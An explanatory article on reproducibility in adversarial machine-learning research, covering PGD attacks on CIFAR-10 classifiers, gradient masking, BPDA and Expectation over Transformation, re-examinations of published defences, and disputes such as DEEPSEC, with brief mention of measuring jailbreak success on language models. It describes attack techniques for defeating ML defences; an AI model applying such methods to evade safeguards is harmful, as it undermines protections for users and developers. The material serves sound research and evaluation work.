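# Reproducibility in adversarial machine-learning research: sharing code, documenting parameters and changing the research question mid-study

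## What an adversarial experiment contains and what it means to reproduce one

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make machine-learning models fail and how developers can prevent it. Researchers design attacks and defences and test them against each other. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes attacks in its taxonomy of the field by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. The best-known product of an attack is an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong or forbidden output. It may be a photograph with faint noise added so that a classifier mislabels it, or a request reworded so that a chatbot answers what its developer trained it to refuse.

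Most results in the field are percentages that depend on many small choices. Another team can check a result only if it knows those choices.

### An attack on an image classifier

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to classify the pictures in CIFAR-10, a public collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and then attacked the network. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255. The attacker may change each number by at most 8. Researchers write this limit as ε = 8, or as ε = 8/255 when they rescale the colour values to run from 0 to 1.

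Their attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), turns ordinary training around. Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the correct ones. PGD leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to raise the loss, one small step at a time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

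Here $x$ is the original picture, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $x^{t}$ the altered picture after $t$ steps. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which the loss $L$ changes as each of the picture's 3,072 colour values increases. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each rate, so every colour value moves by the same step size $\alpha$, which is 2 in this experiment. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted changes, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any value outside the limit to the nearest permitted one.

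A colour value of 100, for example, may end anywhere from 92 to 108. The attack starts from a random point within those limits, say 103. If the sign is positive three times in a row, the value rises to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108.

The network classified 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and to 45.8% under twenty. Accuracy was 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older, less compute-intensive attack that takes a single step of size ε from the original picture.

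These figures were good for 2017, because Mądry and colleagues had trained the network on attacked pictures in the first place. This defence, adversarial training, aims at the problem

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

in which the inner maximum is the attacker's task (find the permitted change $\delta$ that does the most harm) and the outer minimum is the defender's (find weights that keep the average loss low all the same). PGD only approximates the inner maximum. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network of this kind in reasonable time, and a good deal of the field's trouble with unreliable results starts there.

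### The parts of the experiment

| Part | What it fixes | In the CIFAR-10 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The network and its trained weights | A residual network (a common image-classifier design), trained on seven-step PGD pictures |
| Data | The inputs under attack | CIFAR-10 test pictures |
| Threat model | The attacker's goal, knowledge, permitted changes and budget | Any wrong label; full access to the network; each colour value moves by at most 8 |
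| Attack | The procedure that searches for adversarial examples | PGD |
| Attack settings | The numbers and options the procedure needs | Step size 2; 7 or 20 steps; random start |
| Success criterion | The rule for counting a success | The predicted label differs from the correct one |

The threat model is the part that outsiders most easily overlook. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, treats it as a condition of doing science, because without one a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. An attacker with no limits can replace the picture of a frog with a picture of a ship. The limit also needs a way of measuring distance. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, ε bounds the largest change to any single colour value (the $\ell_\infty$ norm). Other papers bound the overall length of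 the change (the $\ell_2$ norm), and the same ε then permits quite different pictures.

The attacker's knowledge matters just as much. The 50.0% above was measured with an attacker who could compute gradients on the network itself, which is called white-box access. Mądry and colleagues also ran seven-step PGD on a separately trained copy, and the original network classified 64.2% of the resulting pictures correctly. When the copy had been trained only on unaltered pictures, the original network got 86.0% right, almost as many as with no attack. The limit ε and the number of steps were the same in all three cases.

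Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Researchers usually report it alongside clean accuracy, the score on unaltered inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives 75.28% robust and 93.6% clean accuracy for the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the *RobustBench* leaderboard at ε = 8/255. *RobustBench* (2020) set out to standardise such tests because evaluation is "often error-prone" and tends to overestimate robustness. The leaderboard score comes from a fixed set of several attacks, while the 2017 score of 45.8% comes from one attack with one group of settings, so the difference between them does not measure nine years of progress.

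Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts or targets on which an attack meets its success criterion. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the network must have been right about the original input. Of every 1,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, the 2017 network labelled 873 correctly before the attack and 458 after twenty steps of PGD. A researcher who counts every wrong answer as a success reports an ASR of 54.2%, which is 100% minus the robust accuracy. One who considers only the pictures that the network labelled correctly before the attack reports 47.5% (415 of 873), assuming that the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one.

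Researchers dispute what counts as a successful attack on a language model, because a reply has no single correct label and a judge (a person, a rule or another model) has to decide. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on the threat model, including the range of harmful requests it covers, on what counts as success, and on how researchers combine attempts. For example, they may score a request on one reply or on the best of many. The judge's mistakes add further error to the estimate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue that two rates can be compared when the underlying probabilities are comparable and each rate validly measures its own probability. Otherwise the comparison is like a medical trial that compares two-year survival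 in one group with three-year survival in the other.

### Reproducing, replicating, generalizing

The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) distinguishes three terms that people mix up in everyday speech. Reproducibility means obtaining consistent results with the same input data, code, methods and conditions of analysis. Replicability means obtaining consistent results across studies that address the same question, each with its own data. Generalizability is the extent to which results apply in contexts or populations that differ from the original.

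To reproduce the 45.8%, a second team takes the original network, test pictures and attack code and runs the twenty steps again. PGD starts from a random point, so the team may get 45.7% or 45.9%. The National Academies accept a stated range of variation when identical results can't reasonably be expected. To replicate the finding, the team trains its own network by the published method, writes its own PGD or collects new photographs, and checks whether adversarial training again protects about half of the pictures. Adversarial researchers tend to share the same few public test sets, so a replication often uses a new implementation on the same data. Generalizability concerns whether the protection also holds for larger photographs or against an attacker who rotates the picture.

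The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large publisher of computing research, for some years used "replicated" and "reproduced" the other way round. According to the National Academies, the ACM took its terms from physical measurement when it introduced badges for papers in 2016. Under the superseded version 1.0 of ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), "Results Replicated" meant that another team had obtained the results using the original team's artifacts (their code, data and similar material), and "Results Reproduced" meant that another team had obtained them without those artifacts. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the two definitions for badges issued after 15 May 2020. The ACM updated its web pages for older papers but did not change the papers themselves, so a PDF from 2019 may still carry a badge in the old sense. Security researchers have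 not settled on a single authority for these terms. *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 744 machine-learning papers of all kinds at security conferences, uses the National Academies' terms.

Reproducibility in this sense is a modest achievement. The National Academies point out that if code contains an undetected error, a second team that runs it may get the same wrong result. Olszewski and colleagues apply the same warning to their own survey.

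The PGD formula shows how this could happen. Mądry and colleagues print the gradient with $x$ where the formula above has $x^{t}$. Suppose a programmer takes that literally, computes the gradient once at the original picture and reuses it at every step. If the attack also starts from the original picture, four steps of 2 carry every colour value to the limit of 8 and the projection holds it there, so the result is the same as FGSM. The network would then score 56.1% where real seven-step PGD gives 50.0%, and everyone who downloaded and ran the code would get 56.1% too. A team that wrote the attack afresh would probably get a different number and start looking for the reason. Replication can expose this kind of fault, and so can reading the code, so publishing code is useful even if nobody runs it.

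### Why a defence is harder to establish than an attack

Attackers and defenders make logically different kinds of claims. In the simplest case, an attacker claims that a successful input exists, such as a picture that differs from the original by no more than 8 in any colour value and that the network mislabels. Anyone who has both pictures and the network can verify this by subtracting one picture from the other and running the network once. The example proves the claim even if the attack code is lost or full of mistakes.

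A defender claims that no permitted change succeeds, which is why Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal". A colour value that is not close to 0 or 255 can take 17 values within the limit, so a single CIFAR-10 picture has up to 17 to the power 3,072 permitted variants, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. Random sampling is of little use. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in a billion cases. The evaluator therefore has to search with an attack, and if the search finds nothing, either the defence works or the search was poor. Carlini and colleagues, several of whom had broken many published defences, write that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable error in how someone applied them.

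Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, put the same point as an inequality. Let $\delta^*(x)$ be the largest change in the model's output that any permitted alteration of $x$ can cause. Then

$$\underline{\delta}(x) \le \delta^*(x) \le \overline{\delta}(x)$$

where an attack supplies the lower bound on the left, because it exhibits one harmful alteration and a worse one may exist. The upper bound has to come from a certificate, a mathematical proof that nothing permitted does more harm than that. For robust accuracy the directions reverse: an attack sets a ceiling. The true robust accuracy of the 2017 network is at most 45.8%, and every better attack can only lower that figure.

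Defenders can still gather evidence that the ceiling is close to the true value. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of a few images and found that the final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The argument is sensible and the test was careful, but they conceded that there might be isolated points with much higher loss that their search had missed.

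Certificates avoid the problem only in part. Carlini and colleagues note that a proof covers only the specific test images it was carried out on. Schwinn and colleagues add that most certification methods have either failed to scale to large datasets or require a great deal of computation, and that a wide gap remains between what certificates guarantee and what attacks find. Both difficulties are worse for language models.

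The attacker's advantage applies only to the claim that an adversarial example exists. If an attacker reports a 90% success rate, or says that a new method beats an old one, others need every part of the experiment to check that measurement. A defender who claims 45.8% robust accuracy already admits that more than half the pictures fail, so one mislabelled picture does not refute the claim; the attacker has to lower the accuracy across the test set. The attack must also respect the stated threat model. If a defender claims robustness up to a certain $\ell_2$ distance, an adversarial example outside that distance may be well worth publishing, but in the view of Carlini and colleagues it does not break the defence.

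In practice, the person who builds a defence is the first to search for its weaknesses, and usually attacks, repairs and attacks again before writing anything down. This is exploratory research, which looks for a hypothesis. Confirmatory research tests a hypothesis that the researchers fixed before they saw the results. Science needs both, but the National Academies ask authors who rely on statistical inference to state which kind they did and when they made their analytic decisions. Otherwise, readers cannot tell a prediction from a hypothesis formed after the results and presented as if it had come first, a practice known as HARKing ("hypothesising after the results are known").

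## Why researchers began to publish defence code and trained models

The field depends on other researchers attacking a defence after its builder has tested it. Between 2017 and 2019, a few researchers attacked batches of published defences, and most of the defences failed. These researchers spent much of their time rebuilding defences from the text of papers, so they asked authors to publish their code and trained networks as well.

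### Ten detectors

By 2017 many attempts to make networks label adversarial examples correctly had failed, and several teams were trying to detect such inputs instead. A detector is an added component that flags a suspicious picture so that the system can reject it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined the ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers on the approach. They could not get code for seven of the ten, even after contacting the authors, so they re-implemented those detectors.

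Researchers tested ten detectors against an attacker who does not know the detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows the method but does not have the trained detector. Against a stronger attack, six did much worse than their designers believed, even when the attacker did not know they existed. The fully informed attacker evaded all ten. Five detectors gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple data.

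One detector runs the network many times with random neurons switched off and flags any picture on which the answers disagree. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on it failed because the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. They then rewrote the loss function and fooled the detector 98% of the time. Anyone who had stopped after the first attack would have reported that the defence worked fairly well.

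An attack designed in this way against the defence under test is called an adaptive attack. In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini (2018) uses a cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places to explain why adaptive attacks are needed. If an attacker breaks the cipher by shifting the letters back, a designer can "fix" it by shifting them 14 places instead. The old attack now fails, but the cipher is no more secure.

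### Nine defences from one conference

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) targeted the papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that argued for robustness against a white-box attacker without a mathematical proof. This excluded two defences with proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. Nine papers remained, one of which proposed a way of analysing adversarial examples that was not intended as a defence.

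Four of the nine teams had published complete code by the time Athalye and colleagues wrote their paper. Athalye and colleagues released their own re-implementation of every defence with their attacks. Carlini and colleagues later reported that re-implementing the defences had taken five times longer than evaluating their security.

Seven of the nine defences relied on making gradients unusable. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially, each within the threat model its authors had stated. They did not break adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues' defence. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 47% at ε = 0.031, close to the 45.8% Mądry and colleagues had reported. They also failed to break a variant of adversarial training, though its authors had claimed much less robustness for it.

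For some of the failures, the change in robust accuracy was large:

| Defence | What it does to the picture | Designers' figure | Re-examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each colour value into a string of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | As above | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | Compresses the picture or rebuilds it from patches, among other methods | Over 60% | 0% |
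| Randomisation | Resizes and pads the picture at random | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the picture towards one that a generative model finds more probable | 46% | 9% |

The rows use different data and limits, so they don't show which defence was best. The second row is the strangest because adding the encoding made the network easier to attack, since adversarial training alone gives nearly 50%. The encoding's designers had trained the network against a weaker attack, and it had not learned to resist the stronger one.

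### How a defence can hide its gradient

PGD uses the gradient, which measures how the loss changes when a colour value changes very slightly. With thermometer encoding, such a small change usually has no effect on the loss. Suppose that colour values run from 0 to 1 and the encoding has ten levels. A value of 0.68 exceeds 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.6, so it becomes 1111110000. A value of 0.69 becomes the same string. The network receives the same input, so the loss doesn't change and the gradient is zero. PGD moves each value according to the sign of its gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so the attack leaves the value unchanged.

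However, the attacker is allowed to change the value by 0.031, and 0.711 becomes 1111111000. Enough such jumps across a picture's 3,072 colour values can change the label. The adversarial examples still exist, but the defence has made gradients useless for finding them, which is called gradient masking.

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design necessarily has this effect, and they distinguish three causes. Some defences contain a step with no useful gradient, as here. Others add randomness, so a gradient computed for one random draw is wrong for the next. A third group passes the picture through so many rounds of computation that the gradient shrinks towards zero or grows far too large.

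Their remedy for the missing slope is the Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). A gradient computation has two halves. The forward pass carries the picture through the layers to an answer and a loss, and the backward pass returns from the loss through the same layers, combining their slopes. BPDA leaves the forward pass alone and replaces the awkward layer with a smooth stand-in on the backward pass only. For level $k$ of an encoding with $l$ levels, the stand-in is a ramp:

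$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1)$$

The real encoding jumps from 0 to 1 as the colour value $x$ passes $k/l$, but the ramp rises gradually, so the attack again has a slope to follow.

Many other defences clean the picture with some procedure $g$, such as JPEG compression, before handing it to an ordinary network $f$. A cleaned picture looks much like the original, so $g(x) \approx x$ and the attacker can treat the slope of $g$ as 1:

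$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker compresses the current picture, computes the network's gradient at the compressed version, uses that gradient to alter the uncompressed picture, and repeats. Each step points slightly the wrong way, so the attack often needs more steps than usual. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in for compression on the forward pass as well as the backward pass, the attack was either completely ineffective or many times weaker.

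For randomised defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws, a technique called Expectation over Transformation. This reduced the accuracy of the randomisation defence in the table to zero, although its designers had dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as "computationally impossible".

The original papers contained signs of some of these failures. The thermometer encoding paper reported 80% accuracy against its white-box attack and 67% against adversarial images made on a different network. An attacker who knows the network can also use images made on another one, so a white-box attack should never do worse. A reader could have suspected gradient masking from those two numbers, but needed a working copy of the defence to prove it.

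### What the 2019 guidelines ask for

In 2019, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues drew general advice from the experience. Among other things, they ask researchers who propose a defence to release the full source code, the trained model and a script that runs the whole defence on an input with a single line.

The guidelines recommend releasing code because even careful evaluations can have subtle and fundamental flaws, and outsiders are much more likely to look for them if they don't have to rebuild the defence first. An eight-page conference paper may also be too short to specify every detail, so the code serves as the definitive description. The guidelines recommend releasing the trained model as well, because some researchers lack the resources to train their own. It should be the same model that produced the published results, since results on another one may not be comparable. They also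 recommend a one-line script that runs the defence on a single image, because developers write code to run large evaluations quickly, while newcomers need a simple and correct way to try one input. The release should include installation instructions that list all the other software the code needs.

Such savings mattered because few papers re-evaluated earlier defences. Carlini and colleagues estimated that there was about one for every ten papers proposing new defences.

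The guidelines also list sanity checks, which test the attack rather than the defence:

- An attack with many steps should do more harm than one with a single step. The 2017 network passes, with 56.1% accuracy under FGSM and 50.0% under seven steps of PGD.
- A larger permitted change should never lower the success rate. With a limit of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker can turn any picture into plain grey, so accuracy above the level of guessing is impossible.
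- An attack with no limit at all should always succeed, if only by replacing the picture with one from another class. A lower rate means that someone has applied the attack wrongly.
- Doubling the number of steps should not raise the success rate any further. By this standard seven steps were too few for the 2017 network, because twenty took off another 4.2 percentage points. At the same limit of 8/255, Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks usually settle within 100 or 1,000 steps of size 1.
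- White-box attacks should beat black-box ones, and on nearly every individual picture, since an average can hide the exceptions.

Carlini and colleagues see few reasonable threat models in which an attacker could run 100 steps of an attack but not 1,000. If a defence appears to withstand 100 steps, its designers therefore can't object that 1,000 would be unfair.

They also warn that their checklist does not prove whether a defence works. An ineffective defence could satisfy every item, and adversarial training, among the strongest defences they knew, did not satisfy them all. Researchers later combined several attacks into a standard package, AutoAttack, which made a basic test easier to run. Not all of the checks apply to language models. Schwinn and colleagues point out that even an unlimited attack on such a model currently fails without considerable manual effort, so a failed attack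 is weaker evidence that the test is faulty.

### What code shows that a paper leaves unclear

The most instructive case is a mistake Athalye and colleagues made when they re-examined Stochastic Activation Pruning (SAP), one of the nine ICLR defences. SAP randomly switches off neurons while the network is running and keeps the more active ones with higher probability. Athalye and colleagues reported that they had reduced its accuracy to 0%. Two years later, SAP's lead designer, Guneet Dhillon, and Carlini showed in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020) that the attack had been run on a faulty re-implementation of SAP, which Carlini had written.

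SAP's designers had averaged the network's output over several random runs. Carlini left the averaging out. A single run with so many neurons missing is less accurate, so to get back to the published accuracy of about 83% on unaltered pictures he had to double the number of random draws that decide which neurons stay. In a layer of $m$ neurons, a neuron drawn with probability $p$ survives $r$ draws with probability

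$$q = 1 - (1-p)^{r}$$

SAP's designers suggested $r = m$. If all the neurons in a wide layer are equally active, about 37% of them drop out at that setting, but only about 14% do at $r = 2m$. The re-implementation used $r = 2m$, which removed much of the randomness meant to protect the network.

The 2018 attack mostly failed against the correct version of SAP. Even with more than 10,000 steps, it made the network give the attacker's chosen label less than half the time. Dhillon and Carlini then tried adversarial examples made on the plain network, without SAP, and 70% of them also fooled the defended network, which is a sign of gradient masking. So they used BPDA, running the real defence on the forward pass and taking gradients from the plain network, which reduced accuracy to 0.1%. The 2018 conclusion about SAP was still right, but the evidence given for it was wrong.

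Dhillon and Carlini say the error would have gone undiscovered if both teams had not released their code, and they call releasing code the only way to promote correct research. The second claim is stronger than this case supports, because SAP's designers had mentioned the averaging in their paper, and Dhillon and Carlini themselves say that the need for a different setting should have revealed the mistake. The two sets of code made it possible to compare the defences line by line.

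Readers can also use published code to correct misprints in a paper. Athalye and colleagues state that the thermometer code is found by rounding down the ramp described above. With ten levels the ramp never exceeds 0.9, so rounding down gives a string of zeros for every colour, while rounding up gives the correct string. Someone who programmed the printed formula would soon notice that the network had stopped working. The misprint in the PGD formula is harder to notice because the attack would still run.

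### Why the trained model matters as well

With only the code, a second team still has to train the network. Training normally starts from random weights, so the new network will differ from the original, sometimes in ways that affect its robustness.

Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy of a detector that reads the inner layers of a network. They found it very difficult to train and "highly sensitive", and they tried several training methods and starting weights. Their copy caught 99% of adversarial examples from simple attacks, as the detector's designers had reported. Against a stronger attack, the best copy they could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of natural images. The match on simple attacks suggests that the copy was sound and that the stronger attack caused the drop, but testing the designers' own trained detector would have removed the doubt.

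The other obstacle is the computing power that training requires. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) proposed a defence that trains a network to give similar outputs for paired pictures. It described adversarial training on the large ImageNet photograph collection "at unprecedented scale" and reported the best robustness so far. A few months later, *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) found that a network trained this way classified 0.6% of pictures correctly under the kind of attack the defence was meant for. A sceptic without much computing power can make that measurement only on a network that somebody else has already trained.

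When a trained model is unavailable, researchers can also end up testing a different version of the defence. Athalye and colleagues attacked PixelDefend using a newer generative model than the original because a trained copy was available. The defence probably fails in the same way with either model, but the attack broke a close variant of PixelDefend rather than the original.

### Public code, wrong results

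In 2017 Carlini and Wagner could obtain code for only three of ten detectors. In 2020 *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, examined thirteen defences from three leading conferences, whose designers had all published their code or supplied it on request. Both sets are small and neither is a random sample, so they can't show how common code sharing was across the field or prove that the re-examinations caused the change. Some researchers still shared code only when asked. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) thanks the designers of its target defences for agreeing to share theirs.

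Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences, which they had picked to illustrate different ideas before they knew which would fail. Most of the designers had tried adaptive attacks of their own, and the tools for better ones already existed. Two years after the ICLR re-examination, one defence used a component that its designers had built to mask gradients. Releasing code had not ensured that these evaluations were correct, but it made them easier to correct, because Tramèr and colleagues read both the code and the papers to work out where each defence might be weak.

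Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, blames the difficulty of the task, a shortage of expert reviewers and poor incentives. Even when code is required, a researcher who spends six months on a defence and then breaks it has a negative result that conferences will not accept.

Shared code can also spread errors. DEEPSEC (2019) was a platform for comparing attacks and defences under uniform conditions, but uniform conditions don't correct for a faulty attack. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, Carlini (2019) found that incorrect implementations made the platform greatly underestimate the effectiveness of both attacks and defences, and that it tested defences with adversarial examples made on undefended networks.

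Released code may also be incomplete or differ from what the authors ran. SABRE, a later defence, ended up with four versions of its code for a single published result, so anyone checking the result first had to find out which version had produced it.

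## Attack settings that change the result, and the move to standard attacks

Even when a defence's code and trained model are public, its measured robust accuracy depends on how the evaluator sets up the attack. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with Ensemble Diversity, one of the thirteen defences they examined, which combines several networks trained to differ in how they rank the wrong labels. Its designers had reported 48.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues used the designers' evaluation code and the same trained networks, and kept the permitted change to each picture the same. Tripling the step size lowered the accuracy to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250, after which more steps made no difference. Making three attempts per picture lowered it to 7%. A different kind of attack then lowered it to 5%, and to 0% when repeated a few times.

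The 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues therefore ask authors to report every setting and how they chose it. For an attack on an image classifier, these are the main ones:

| Setting | What to record | How it can move robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Limit and norm | ε and the distance it bounds | A larger ε can only lower the true figure; the same ε permits different pictures under another norm |
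| Pixel scale and normalisation | The range of colour values, and whether ε applies before or after normalisation | A mix-up can shrink or enlarge the real limit several times over |
| Step size | The size of each move and any rule for reducing it | Small steps may never reach the limit; large ones may jump over adversarial examples |
| Steps | The number in each attempt | Too few leave the search unfinished and the figure too high |
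| Starting point | The original picture, a random point or a picture the network already mislabels | A new starting point can lead the search out of a region with useless gradients |
| Restarts | The number of attempts per picture | Extra attempts can break more pictures, often lowering accuracy by ten points or more |
| Loss function | The exact formula | A poor choice can leave the attack with no gradient to follow |
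| Stopping rule | Whether a success at any step counts, or only the final picture | Counting only the final picture misses successes that the attack passed on the way |
| Test subset | Which pictures, and how many | With 1,000 pictures and accuracy near 50%, sampling error alone is about three points either way |
| Random seed | The number that fixes the random choices, and the spread over several seeds | A single run may be unusually good or bad |
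| Numerical precision | The number format and any rescaling of the network's scores | Rounding can turn a small gradient into zero |
| Query budget | How often the attack may run the network | Some black-box attacks need over 100,000 queries, and a smaller budget makes the defence look stronger |

Most mistakes with these settings flatter the defence, because a badly configured attack finds fewer adversarial examples.

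Mistakes with the pixel scale are easy to make. Papers use both ε = 8/255 and ε = 0.031, which is slightly smaller. On the scale from 0 to 255, 0.031 is 7.9, so an attacker who has to save the picture as an ordinary image file can change each colour value by at most 7, rather than 8. Many programs also normalise a picture before classifying it, by subtracting an average colour value and dividing by a measure of the spread. If a program divides by 0.25 and the attack applies its limit of 8/255 afterwards, the real limit on the original picture is 2/255.

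### An attack that never reaches its limit

Suppose an evaluator states a limit of ε = 8/255 and runs PGD for seven steps of 1/255 from the original picture. No colour value, on the 0–255 scale, can then change by more than 7, so the evaluator has tested a limit of 7/255 and reported it as 8/255. The attack will miss any adversarial example that needs a change of 8, however good the gradients are. FGSM, which takes a single step of 8/255, might do more harm than this seven-step attack, and a reader could mistake that result for a sign of gradient masking.

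An eighth step would reach the limit only where the gradient keeps the same sign throughout, since a single step backwards leaves the value two short. With a random start, the distance can be longer. A value that starts at 92 must move 16 to reach 108, and seven steps of 1 take it only to 99, still below the original 100. Even the seven steps of 2 that Mądry and colleagues used cover only 14. The number of steps multiplied by the step size should comfortably exceed ε when the attack starts from the original picture, and 2ε when it starts from a random point.

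Ensemble Diversity's designers had used ten steps of ε/10, which take a colour value from its original level to the limit only if every step goes in the same direction. They also found that PGD did better when it started from the original picture than with the usual random start. Tramèr and colleagues thought this odd and suspected that the attacks had not converged. Ten such steps can't move a value from one edge of the permitted range to the other, which supports their suspicion.

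Adding steps doesn't always strengthen an attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD for 1,000 steps with seven step sizes. The loss stopped rising after a few steps unless the step size was extremely small, and extremely small steps ended with no better results. Croce and Hein concluded that the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

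### Loss functions and rounding

PGD tries to raise whatever loss the evaluator chooses, and the usual choice is cross-entropy. The network gives each class $i$ a score $z_i$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p_i$ that add up to 1. Cross-entropy is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct label, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

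When the network gives the correct label a probability $p_y$ close to 1, every other probability is close to 0, so both terms are nearly zero. Computers store numbers with limited precision and may round these terms to exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow.

A network can have this property without being any more robust. Suppose a network chooses between two classes and gives them scores of 5 and 3, so the first has a probability of 88%. Multiplying all scores by 100 doesn't change the label the network gives any picture. But the scores are now 500 and 300, and the second class has a probability of about $10^{-87}$, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Croce and Hein did the reverse with a published CIFAR-10 defence. With the original scores, almost every entry in the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the scores by a constant made the attack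 much more effective.

They also proposed a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{w - z_y}{s_1 - s_3}$$

Here $w$ is the highest score of any wrong class, and $s_1$ and $s_3$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. For scores of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, the loss is (3 − 5)/(5 − 1), or −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100, to give 500, 300 and 100, leaves the loss at −0.5. The loss becomes positive when a wrong class has the highest score.

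Croce and Hein's improved version of PGD left one defended network with an accuracy of 89.48% when it used the cross-entropy loss and 0.00% when it used a form of the DLR loss that targets nine wrong labels in turn. The difference is usually much smaller. Across 43 networks, PGD with a well-chosen fixed step size left an average accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with DLR.

### The dispute over DEEPSEC

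The DEEPSEC platform shows how several such errors can combine. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, Carlini (2019) examined the platform's versions of four attacks and one defence and found a significant flaw in each. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, DEEPSEC reported a 30.4% success rate for FGSM at ε = 0.3, but Carlini's version reached 66% on the same network. DEEPSEC reported 82.4% for PGD, where earlier work had reported 100%.

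DEEPSEC tested adversarial training as a defence, but it trained partly on unaltered pictures, used a network that was too small, and stopped after 20 passes through the training data instead of 83. These differences may explain why DEEPSEC ranked a weaker form of adversarial training higher.

They also did not report how much their results varied. When Carlini ran their FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. If another attack varied as much, single runs of the two attacks would have to differ by about 19 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

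DEEPSEC tested two attacks against adversarial training on different sets of pictures, so their success rates can't be compared. It tried LLC only with the 134 pictures that had fooled an undefended network, and reported a 39% success rate. It tried ILLC, a stronger attack that repeats LLC in small steps, with all 1,000 pictures, and reported only 16.3%. LLC therefore fooled the defence with about 52 pictures and ILLC with 163.

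DEEPSEC also ranked defences by their average performance over many attacks, whereas a real attacker would use whichever attack works. Athalye and colleagues had recommended scoring each picture by the attack that works best on it. Suppose two attacks each fool a network on a different half of the pictures. The average robust accuracy is 50%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on every picture.

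Carlini's most basic objection was that DEEPSEC made its adversarial examples on undefended networks and replayed them against the defences. He raised this on the project's GitHub page in *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (Carlini, 2019). DEEPSEC's designers replied there that their paper had assumed an attacker who knows the network but is unaware of the defence. They argued that adaptive attacks depend heavily on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove that a particular one is the best. They added that users could attack most of the defended networks directly by loading them into the software in place of the undefended one.

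Carlini answered that the abstract, the conclusion and every general claim should then state the restriction. DEEPSEC called the defences "more or less effective", and a conference speaker had already quoted it as evidence that they work against white-box attacks. DEEPSEC was right that adaptive attacks are hard to standardise, but a replayed attack is still not a white-box test of the defence, and readers had evidently mistaken it for one.

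### Why designers' own attacks misled them

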